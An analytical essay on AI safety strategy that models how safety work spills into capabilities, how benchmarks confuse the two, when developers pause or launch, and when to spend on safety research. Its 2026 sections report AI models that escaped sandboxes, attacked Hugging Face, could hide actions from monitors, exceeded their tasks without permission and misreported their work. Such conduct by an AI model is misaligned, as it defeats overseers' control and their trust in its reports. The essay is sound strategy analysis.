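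In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, which is about jobs at the leading AI companies, Remmelt Ellen argues more broadly that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building those capabilities. He adds that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit idealistic capability researchers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at these companies can be the best step for some people, even in jobs outside safety. 80,000 Hours also wrote, in an article Ellen quotes, that much of the work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous. Neither side estimates how much safety work contributes to capabilities.

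### Subtracting the spillover

Suppose some work brings the solution to the safety problem one year nearer and also brings AGI k years nearer. The gap between AGI and the solution, Z − X, then shrinks by 1 − k years instead of by a full year. For small changes, the value of the work is therefore its value without the spillover, multiplied by

1 − k

In the lopsided race from the earlier correlation table, where safety is expected ten years after AGI and the dates are uncorrelated, a year of safety progress lowers the chance that safety is late by 2.2 percentage points. If the same work also brings AGI forward by 0.3 years (k = 0.3), the reduction is only 1.5 points. At k = 1, the work doesn't change the chance. Above 1, it makes safety more likely to be late, by 1.1 points at k = 1.5. All these inputs are invented.

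The two-date career calculator can already represent this, because it lets a worker speed up both clocks. If the worker speeds up safety research by s and capability research by c, then k = c/s, and for small permanent speed-ups the fall in P(doom) is about

p × r × (1 − r) × (s − c)

where r is again the chance that AGI comes first. In the first worked example, s was 0.1% and the worker lowered P(doom) by 0.0117 percentage points. With c = 0.03%, the figure is 0.0082.

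For most individual workers, k is probably small because the capability field is much larger than the safety field. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capability researchers (invented numbers), and that one extra safety researcher also advances capabilities as much as half a capability researcher would. That person speeds up safety by 0.1% and capabilities by 0.0025%, so k is only 0.025. To reach k = 1, they would have to advance capabilities as much as 20 full-time capability researchers. Hardly anyone does that by accident, though the inventors of a technique that the whole industry adopts might.

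A commenter on Ellen's post argued that if safety-minded people turn down jobs at AI companies, less careful people will take them. If so, much of the spillover would have happened anyway, but so would some of the safety work. Replacement therefore lowers both c and s, and k may hardly change. This effect matters more when a company would have paid for only the commercially useful part of a project. Someone who does only the part the company wouldn't have paid for could have a very low k.

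The multiplier 1 − k assumes that p is constant. If earlier AGI is deadlier, spillovers do more harm than the formula implies.

Bringing AGI sooner does less harm if more capable AI speeds up safety research, a coupling the calculator can't represent. Suppose that for each year sooner AGI comes, the solution comes q years sooner because researchers get better AI assistants earlier. The multiplier becomes 1 − k × (1 − q). With k = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the year of safety progress is worth 1.9 points instead of 1.5.

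### Safety scores that rise with capability

A researcher who wants to keep k low needs a way to tell safety progress from capability progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) can distinguish the two. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

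| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite a trick prompt | −31% |
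| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with each other, so the four safety benchmarks at the top of the table were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that the same was true of around half the safety benchmarks. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as safety progress, which the researchers call safetywashing.

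These correlations show that capable models score well on a test. They don't measure k, which depends on whether work aimed at the test makes models more capable. A researcher might make a model more truthful without improving anything else about it. Still, if a team's only evidence of safety progress is a higher TruthfulQA score, the team can't rule out that it has mostly been doing capability research.

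The models in that study are now old, but later work supports its suggested distinction between what a model knows about good behaviour and how it behaves. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether models say things they don't believe under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, general capability and safety were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.10.

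Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with more general knowledge were clearly better at judging whether another agent's actions were unsafe. But these models were no better at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and seemed somewhat worse. The correlation between general knowledge and avoiding this behavior was −0.44 across 21 models but shrank to −0.16 in an expanded set of 40, so the direction is uncertain.

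*aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of models from several developers, concludes that how safely a model behaves depends mainly on the alignment training its developer does after the initial training. This makes a low k more plausible, since developers can apparently change safety a lot without changing capability much. Safety work could still advance capability through sales. A model that never leaks its owner's files is easier to sell than one that does, even if it is no more capable, and the revenue can pay for more capability research.

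### Waiting until the risk is low enough

Faster safety research might also bring AGI nearer without any spillover of techniques. Suppose a developer has a finished AGI and will launch it as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls to some fixed level. If the risk starts at R₀ and falls at a continuous rate λ, it reaches the threshold R* after

T = ln(R₀ / R*) / λ

years. For example, if the risk starts at 40%, the threshold is 20% and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the launch comes after 6.6 years. If safety research goes twice as fast, the launch comes after 3.3 years, and the risk is still 20%. The extra research has brought the benefits of AGI forward but hasn't made anyone safer. In terms of the last formula, k is 1, because every year gained on safety brings the launch a year nearer. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms behave in a similar way, since they move only as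 fast as the safety threshold does.

Under these assumptions, lowering the risk requires lowering the threshold. If campaigners or regulators persuade the developer to wait until the risk falls to 10% instead of 20%, the developer launches after 13.2 years at the original pace of research.

The argument fails if something other than the threshold sets the launch date. The next table uses the same starting risk and pace of research as before.

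| What sets the launch date | Risk at launch, normal research | Risk at launch, research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% threshold | 20% | 20% |
| A rival forces a launch after two years | 32% | 26% |
| The AGI isn't ready for ten years | 14% | 5% |

When competition forces a developer to launch before the risk has fallen to its threshold, all the extra safety research goes into lowering the risk. The same is true when the AGI isn't ready until long after the risk has fallen below the threshold. The threshold argument applies only if the developer already has the system, is waiting only for safety, and can wait.

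Even a developer in that position might not keep a fixed threshold. Suppose it launches when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk of catastrophe by enough to justify the delay. If research goes twice as fast, each year of waiting reduces the risk by more, so the developer has a reason to wait for a lower risk. If the right threshold was 20% before, it is now 10%. In this example the developer reaches 10% after 6.6 years, so it launches on the same date as before with half the risk.

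The developer may also misjudge the risk. If it thinks the risk is half its true level, it will launch immediately, at a true risk of 40%. A researcher who corrects the estimate delays the launch by 6.6 years and halves the risk, without making the system safer. This work has a negative k because it delays AGI. Research that only makes a system *look* safer brings AGI closer, so its k is positive.

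### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, safety failures interrupted development at two leading companies. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer on models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

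OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after announcing the pause.

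During that pause, security work was on the critical path to AGI. If engineers had secured the training environments a day sooner, OpenAI could have resumed training a day sooner. The work's k was briefly close to 1 for OpenAI's own progress, although the work presumably also made later training safer.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI waited long enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

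### A delayed release is not a delayed AGI

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. The model didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't reliably stay within its assigned task, get permission for its actions or tell users accurately what it had done (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*). Jain also said it had regressed in two respects (etnet, *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型*, 2026).

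This looks like the effect of a release threshold, but a model's release date isn't the date AGI arrives. A company that doesn't sell a model can still learn from building it and may use it for its own research. It loses some revenue and customer feedback, which might slow it down slightly.

OpenAI's next release suggests that its progress didn't stop. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model released outside the company that met OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a problem similar to one of those that had stopped GPT-6.1. Since this comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. But the result makes it hard to believe that OpenAI holds every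 release to a fixed standard on every measure.

The training pauses are better evidence of a delay to AGI, but only a short one. Even if OpenAI lost every day of both pauses, it lost less than four weeks. The delay was probably shorter, because the summer pause covered only some of the training, and staff can prepare for later runs while they wait. If another company reaches AGI first, OpenAI's pauses may not have changed the date.

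Pauses could become longer if safety takes up a growing share of the work as models grow. Canale tried to measure this for small open models. In one dataset, training a model to resist attacks took about four times as much computing power when the model was ten times as large, so the computing power needed for safety grew more slowly than the model. Correcting false answers took hardly any more computing power for larger models, and the results for sycophancy were inconclusive. These are early results from a single author, who makes no claim about the most capable models.

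### Anthropic's changed pledge

If companies always stopped when their safety work fell behind, AGI could never get far ahead of safety. An impact model that assumed the two were independent would then overstate the risk, because it would include many worlds in which companies kept going.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

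Anthropic's pause in the summer shows that a company may stop some training without such a pledge. But suspending some environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development while a rival catches up. A model in which safety failures delay AGI should therefore make the delay depend on how far ahead the leading developer is. The delay could be close to zero if two developers are nearly level.

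## Does dependence make safety work done now worth more or less?

If AI does much of the safety research in the last year or two before AGI, some of today's safety work will turn out to have been unnecessary. Other work will matter more, because it determines how much useful research people can get out of the AI. A small example with invented numbers shows both effects.

Suppose people do 5 units of safety research a year, so that one unit is a fifth of the whole field's yearly output, and AGI arrives in ten years. Nobody knows how much research will be enough. It could be anything from 10 to 1,000 units, spread evenly on a log scale, which makes 10 to 100 units as likely as 100 to 1,000. If the field has done R units by the time AGI arrives, the chance that it has done enough is

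P = ln(R / 10) / ln(100)

and one more unit raises that chance by about 1 / (R × ln(100)). Without any help from AI, the field does 50 units. P is then 35%, and one more unit adds 0.43 percentage points.

A log scale is reasonable when people don't know how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of working on such a problem often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests that someone is uncertain enough to use a log scale if no range from X to 10X holds more than about 30% of the probability. The example fails this test because it puts 50% in each such range. A range from 1 to 10,000 units would pass, and would halve the marginal values in the table below without changing their order.

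### Substitutes and complements

If AI makes the field 20 times as productive in the final year, the first nine years still yield 45 units, but the last yields 100, for a total of 145. P rises to 58%, and one more unit of early research adds only 0.15 percentage points. The same human effort in the final year, with AI assistance, would add 2.8 percentage points.

Early research of this kind is a substitute for AI labour, because AI could do it later. Early work that makes AI labour more productive or more trustworthy is a complement. Suppose people spend one unit of early effort on better tests that make AI labour 5% more productive. The final year then yields 105 units instead of 100, which adds 0.74 points.

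AI labour also counts only if people can trust it, and they may not be able to if the AI is scheming or makes mistakes that are hard to spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they can trust it. If they can't, the field does its usual 5 units in the final year and ends up with 50. Early work that raises the chance of trust by two percentage points adds 2% of the difference between 58% and 35%, or 0.46 percentage points.

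The table shows how much each kind of early work adds to the chance of success, in percentage points.

| Early work | No AI help | AI help, certainly trustworthy | AI help, 50% chance of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of direct research | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Making AI labour 5% more productive | 0 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Raising the chance of trust by two points | 0 | – | 0.46 |

These figures are benefits, and nobody knows how much effort it takes to achieve them. One unit of effort might raise productivity by much more or much less than 5%. In the last column, a unit of effort does as much good as direct research if it makes AI labour about 4% more productive or raises the chance of trust by about 1.3 percentage points. If the whole field switched to work on trust for a year, it would therefore have to raise that chance by more than six percentage points to justify the switch.

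Making AI labour trustworthy is worth more if people would otherwise use untrustworthy labour without noticing, and deploy an unsafe AGI because the research looked good. The chance of success in those cases would be zero instead of 35%, so raising the chance that AI labour is trustworthy by two percentage points would raise the overall chance of success by 1.2 points.

So the link between capabilities and safety research changes which early safety work is best, rather than scaling the value of all of it by the same factor. In the example, direct research loses about two-thirds of its value if AI labour is certain to be trustworthy, while work that would have been useless without AI becomes the best option. An impact model that assigns a single value to a year of safety work can't represent this.

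### Work that AI can't speed up

Some early work gains value even though it doesn't help AI labour. Suppose AGI goes well only if people solve two problems, a technical one that AI can help with and a political one that it can't. Each gets half the field's effort, and each needs an unknown amount of work between 5 and 500 units. If the two difficulties are unrelated, the chance of solving both without AI help is 12%, and one more unit of work on either problem raises that chance by 0.30 percentage points.

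If AI gives the same twentyfold help in the last year, but only on the technical problem, the chance of solving both problems rises to 20%. One more early unit of technical research then adds 0.10 points, and one more unit of political work adds 0.50. Political progress was often wasted before because the technical problem remained unsolved, and AI makes that less likely.

### Does AI add to human research or multiply it?

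In the first version of the example, AI labour is added to what people have done. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online post from 2025, contrasts this with a multiplicative model in which people increasingly supervise the AI. How much they get out of it then depends on how well they understand the subject, since they have to direct the research and judge its results. What researchers learn now could therefore multiply how much they get out of AI later.

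In the example, people have done 45 units of work by the time the AI-assisted year begins. Suppose the productivity of AI labour is proportional to the amount of earlier work. One more early unit then makes AI labour 2.2% more productive and adds 2.2 units to the final year, on top of the unit itself. The early unit is then worth 0.48 points, slightly more than if AI gave no help. An early unit is worth at least as much as it would be without AI if it makes AI labour at least 1.9% more productive.

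Readers of the post disagreed about how long human understanding will matter. One found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because otherwise they couldn't tell a good answer from a convincing wrong one. Another expected the supervisor's knowledge to stop being the bottleneck fairly soon. They thought scalable oversight would help more, because it would let people use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe, which would help with every research problem. The author replied that nobody can tell whether the risk has stayed the same, because nobody can measure it scientifically, and that measuring it would itself take fundamental research.

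Anthropic's August 2026 experiment gives a little evidence on both sides, since a survey of earlier research seemed to help the agents but a human researcher's idea made no clear difference. But the experiment used only problems with automatic scores, where a supervisor's judgement matters least.

### Ord's account of timing

The philosopher Toby Ord discussed when to do which kind of work in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), long before AI could do any of it. His main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people see a problem less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He also mentioned that later tools might make the same work easier, which is the effect in the example.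 He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have had if done later.

Other work is better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, finding this out sooner saves more effort, so Ord favoured early work on what he called course setting. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Recruiting can grow exponentially for a while, and he guessed that an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Research with many stages that must be done in order also needs an early start, although he was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

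Ord made exceptions for early technical research that helps people decide whether a risk is real, makes the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or keeps a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. But he said this research is valuable because of its effect on direction and growth.

In 2014, Ord was writing with 25 to 35 years in mind, because experts in a recent survey had given a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent among them had said 2050. Much of that time has passed. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. The median is only twelve years away, which leaves recruits much less time to recruit others. Money invested at the ordinary returns he assumed in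 2014 wouldn't double in that time.

Ord still thinks the people working on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding an organisation, completing a PhD or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will remain their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

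The 80% figure accounts only for the risk of AI arriving too soon. A slow project can also lose value because AI could do the same work cheaply by the time it is finished. That risk is greater for a five-year series of experiments than for an organisation, which is useful partly because of the people it has trained and the trust it has built.

### Hedging against an early AGI

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a further reason to work early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and more people will probably work on the problem later. If the risk arrives early, little work will have been done on it, so each unit of work will count for more because extra work has diminishing returns.

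In the example, without AI help, one more unit adds 0.87 points if AGI arrives in five years and 0.22 points if it arrives in twenty. If both are equally likely, the average is 0.54, compared with 0.43 when AGI is certain to arrive in ten years. Early AGI therefore deserves much more attention than its probability alone would justify.

AI assistance weakens this argument for direct research. If the year before AGI always yields 100 units, the early world's research total is closer to the late one's. One more unit adds 0.18 points if AGI arrives in five years and 0.11 if it arrives in twenty, so it is worth about 1.6 times as much in the early world, instead of four times. Trust still matters much more in the early world, since people would have little else to rely on. Two points of trust add 0.68 points in the early world and 0.29 in the late one.

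Ord told Wiblin in a podcast interview that work aimed at short timelines also has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected. He still recommends a balanced portfolio. In *Broad Timelines*, he says that professionals in the field already hedge strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it.

### Leaving research to the endgame

Steven Byrnes uses the term "endgame safety" for work done at the last moment, when people are already experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, from early 2023, he agrees that some work has to wait until then. For example, nobody can check what a bug in a line of AGI source code would do until someone has written the code. But he rejects the argument that researchers will know more by then, so safety resources should move from the present to the endgame.

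Byrnes's main objection is that they will have very little time. If a careful developer waits, a less careful one will probably deploy AGI first. Hiring ten times as many people doesn't make research ten times as fast, and a sudden expansion would bring in less competent people who need training. Byrnes thinks clearing up basic confusions about AGI may take years, and winning broad agreement on counterintuitive ideas may take years more. Tools and infrastructure also take time to design, build and debug.

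Early research can also influence which kind of AGI people build. Once one approach is widely known and nearly finished, a safer alternative has little chance of catching up. Having a misbehaving system to study doesn't guarantee a solution either. Researchers might make a deceptive system better at hiding its deception, or discover that the whole approach is wrong only after it is too late to start again.

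Byrnes's argument about hiring applies less strongly to AI labour than to human labour. A company can copy a trained agent without recruiting or training anyone. An agent can also work faster than a person, which shortens the research even when each step depends on the one before. If AI can do conceptual research well, years of it might fit into months. Whether it can is very uncertain, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions made no substantial progress. And faster thinking wouldn't do much to speed up public persuasion or legislation, or to make a rival approach to AGI competitive at the last minute.

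One reader of Byrnes's essay agreed with it but added that alignment research needs some progress in capabilities. The reader wrote that alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had been frozen at its 2007 level for fifty years, but that the field was still very far from stalling.

Another reader suggested that an earlier endgame might be better for safety. If only three companies have the most powerful models and one of them concentrates on safety, perhaps a third of automated research will be about safety. If there are eight such companies two years later, the share might be an eighth. The total amount of safety research need not fall, since the safety-focused company would still be there, but the additional companies could bring AGI nearer and leave less time to use AI labour. The reader acknowledged that the argument works only if AI can do useful alignment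 research before AGI arrives, and considered this one of the main points of disagreement.

Some of Byrnes's critics doubted that anyone held the crude views he attacked, so he added milder versions. The milder version of the argument about waiting is that some work has to happen now and some in the endgame, and people should plan for both. Byrnes says this is obviously true. The disagreement is about how much work to leave until later.

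### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model turns the same choice into a calculation about money. A single funder divides its spending between research, which includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models, and influence over the people who develop AGI. Unspent money earns interest. If x is the amount spent on research in a year and R is the stock of research, the stock changes at the rate

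R′ = x^η × R^α − λR

The exponent η controls diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer set it to 0.3, so doubling the yearly budget yields only 23% more new research. With their default of α = 0, the stock of existing research doesn't affect how much new research a given budget produces. They set λ to 0.03, so about 3% of the stock goes out of date each year. Influence follows a similar equation but fades much faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and costs more as other groups compete for it.

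Research and influence combine into a single measure, preparedness (S). The chance of success is an S-shaped function of it:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l controls how steep the curve is. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise

∫ g(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where g is again the density of the AGI date and d is a discount rate, set to 2% a year, for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. This is the same structure as in the career calculator. The funder's spending changes Q, but the date of AGI has no effect on how much research a given budget buys.

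With Cook and Corlouer's inputs, the best schedule typically spends between 5% and 35% of capital a year in the first decade, with the highest rates when timelines are short and the safety problem is hard. They estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3%. When they later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was only 4–6% a year. Their starting capital of $4 billion is out of date, because more than half of the wealth in the estimate behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published.

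In an alternative version, the community has a stock of skills, people and trust instead of money. It can let this capacity grow or "crunch", which means using it up on immediately useful work. If the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, the best plan at first uses up no more than about 3% of capacity a year. If the median is 2030, it uses up 5–10% a year at first. This is close to Ord's advice to build capacity early and do more direct work later.

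### What a fire alarm changes

Cook and Corlouer's main results leave out the fire alarm, a period of warning before AGI. A six-month alarm in which the funder spends 10% of its money raises utility, the discounted chance of success, by a relative 36%. A one-year alarm in which it spends 20% raises utility by a relative 56%. If these increases apply to the 0.32 they report for their standard budget, utility rises to about 0.43 or 0.49.

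In the model, the fire alarm increases early spending, even though a chance to spend money later sounds like a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer call this result perhaps unexpected. Two changes in the inputs may explain it. During the alarm, the exponent for research spending falls to 0.05, so doubling the last-minute budget buys only 3.5% more research, and there is little point in saving for it. Early research also becomes more useful in the final period, because α, the exponent for existing research, rises from 0 to 0.3. A funder that enters the alarm with twice as much existing research therefore gets 23% more new research during it.

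Cook and Corlouer think the few researchers still able to do useful work by then would gain little from outside money but could build on earlier research. The estimates are rough, though. Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some inputs.

### Does the missing link matter?

Cook and Corlouer don't expect the independence assumption to matter much. They suggest that users who disagree could raise the returns to research during the fire alarm or make research cheaper over time. The second change wouldn't really remove the assumption, because the cost would fall on a fixed schedule, so research in 2035 would cost the same whether AGI was one year away or thirty.

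The size of the effect depends on how much AI helps. If AI only doubles the field's output in the final year of the ten-year example, one more early unit of direct research is worth 0.39 points instead of 0.43, and Cook and Corlouer's view is still mostly right. If AI multiplies output by five, the unit is worth 0.31 points, and if by 20, it is worth 0.15. Cook and Corlouer wrote in 2022, when AI systems could do very little research by themselves.

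The effect on saving can be even larger. Suppose a funder has ten years' worth of money, knows that AGI will arrive in ten years and ignores interest. Suppose also that research output grows with spending to the power of 0.3, as in Cook and Corlouer's standard case. Without AI help, the funder should spend the same amount every year. If AI help lets a normal year's budget buy 20 times as much research in the final year, the funder should save 89% of the money for that year, which produces about one and a half times as much research as even spending.

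If the final year's exponent is 0.05, Cook and Corlouer's fire-alarm value, the best share to save for that year falls from 89% to about 30%. How much to save depends heavily on whether last-minute money can buy research done by AI, which would require access to the best models and enough computing power. The calculation also assumes that the funder knows when AGI will arrive. A funder that saves nearly everything for a year it can't predict may still have most of its money unspent when AGI arrives.

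On an S-shaped curve, AI help can make direct early work more valuable when the field would otherwise have had little chance of success. In the ten-year example, by contrast, extra research always has diminishing returns, so AI help makes one more unit of direct research worth less. On the S-shaped curve, one more unit of preparedness adds l × Q × (1 − Q) to the chance of success, Q, and this gain is largest when Q is 50%. In Cook and Corlouer's medium-difficulty case, l is 0.10 and Q would be 10% if AGI arrived immediately, so one more unit would add 0.9 percentage points. If AI help raised Q to 50%, one more unit would add 2.5 points. If it raised Q to 90%, the gain would fall back to 0.9 points.

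A user could represent all of this by changing the model's inputs, but would still learn only how to divide money between years, and between research and influence. Because the model has only one stock of research, it can't show that tests for AI researchers have become more valuable while experiments that AI could run have become less valuable.

The timing results are also sensitive to the forecast of the AGI date. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated that a funder who was nearly certain of a 2039 median and switched to a 2027 median would gain about 40% in utility by adopting the new best schedule, while the opposite switch would gain about 20%. Small changes in the funder's confidence made little difference. These gains are about as large as those from a fire alarm, so a funder who leaves out AI assistance may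 lose as much as one who is badly wrong about the date.

### Preparing for AI researchers

Several writers who expect AI to do most safety research later have asked what people should do first. One reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommended scalable oversight, problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy and very conceptual research, and problems that people could make suitable for AI to work on within a few years. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, may include problems of this last kind. If people first define what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, AI systems could search for explanations that fit the definition.

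*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by someone at the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends preparing good measures of progress that are hard to game, because people may have to choose between thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand any of them. It also suggests that some researchers write detailed proposals for experiments instead of running them, so that AI systems can start work as soon as they are good enough. This approach suits research that can run in parallel better than research in which each result determines the next step.

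The author distinguishes automating a process that people have already designed from automating the research itself. For example, AI can already write large numbers of tests for known kinds of misbehaviour. Ideally, a developer could use each new model in such a process and get better safety tests the same day. The author was much more sceptical about whether the AI of the time could come up with research ideas. Anthropic's 2026 experiments have since shown that AI can do so for problems where results can be clearly scored.

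*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. It therefore calls for tools, benchmarks, research proposals and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them), and for companies to give safety researchers privileged access to their systems. Its author spent about a week on the forecast and warns readers not to put much weight on it.

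Preparation can be worth a lot if it prevents delays. Suppose safety researchers in the ten-year example need six months to fit AI systems into their work. The final year then yields 52.5 units instead of 100, and the chance of success falls from 58% to 49%. Each week of delay loses the amount of research that the whole field does in 19 weeks at its ordinary pace, so spending months now to save a few days later could be worthwhile.

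Some organisations have started to prepare. According to notes by David Demitri Africa, Anthropic encourages its staff to have AI do as much of their jobs as possible, and makes videos of Claude carrying out tasks so that people can check its work more easily. Carlsmith warns that automated alignment research could also fail for practical reasons, including a shortage of training data, time, money, computing power or staff. His only answer to these problems is to do the necessary work.

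Preparation can also come too early. The post from Apollo Research predicts that AI systems as good as top human researchers will make almost all of it obsolete, but still considers it worthwhile because a head start of a few months lets people use each AI system to make the next one safer. In the example, suppose that tools which make AI labour 5% more productive lose half their benefit every two years. If people build them two years before AI can use them, the tools add 0.37 points. If people build them nine years before, the tools add only 0.03, less than the 0.15 from direct research. Direct research is better when AI is more than about four and a half years from being able to use the tools. Ord's point about nearsightedness therefore applies to preparation too.

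Long lead times are a reason to start safety work now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which will probably take a long time and is more useful if AGI is far off. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most useful if AGI is near. Forethought warns that postponing work aimed at long timelines sometimes has a downside.

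People may also be able to influence what early AI labour does. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that automated research could change the world that more powerful AI arrives in, so speeding up beneficial uses of AI may be a good way to reduce risk. That could mean persuading the people who control computing power to allocate more of it to safety research, or preparing safety researchers to use new systems immediately.

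All of this advice relies on forecasts of which research AI will be able to do, which are often wrong. Someone who gives up an experimental project because they expect AI to do it within three years may find that AI still can't, or that AGI arrived first. People also learn from experiments on current models which questions to ask and how to recognise a bad result, although they can become overconfident if those models behave differently from AGI. If the whole field stopped doing research to prepare for automated research, fewer people would be able to tell whether the AI's research was good.

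## If safety progress depends on capability, when is extra time worth most?

Delaying AGI gives safety researchers more time, but a month with an AGI-capable system to study may be worth more to them than a year without one. The simplest models of when to launch advanced AI exclude this possibility because safety progress in them depends only on elapsed time.

### When only the calendar matters

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls minimalist, weighs two kinds of risk. Each year humanity runs some risk λ of destroying itself in other ways, for example with engineered diseases or nuclear weapons. A successful superintelligence would end that risk, but launching it carries a one-off risk p(t), which falls as safety research goes on. The chance that humanity comes through both is

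e^(−λt) × [1 − p(t)]

and it is highest when the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, is growing by the same proportion each year as the background risk. When p is small, this means waiting as long as another year takes more percentage points off the launch risk than the background risk adds. If p falls continuously at a rate r, the right moment comes when

p = λ / (λ + r)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and AI risk falling by about 10% a year, humanity should launch when AI risk is down to about 1%. Someone who fears for their own survival may not wait that long. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch when AI risk is about 9%.

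Bostrom's first model asks the same question on behalf of the people now alive. Before the launch they die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, which gives them 40 more years on average. After a successful launch the rate drops to m₁, or 1/1400, because medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. A failed launch kills everybody. The risk of failure at time t is

p₀ × e^(−rt)

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).) The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

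t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch immediately.

Suppose p₀ is 50% and the risk falls by 20% a year. Then r is 0.223, the number in the brackets is 5.1, and the best delay is 7.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress. Its last column applies Binder's rule, with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

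| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay for people now alive | Risk at that launch | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% | 117 years |
| 8% | 9.6 years | 22% | 45 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 21 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 3 years |

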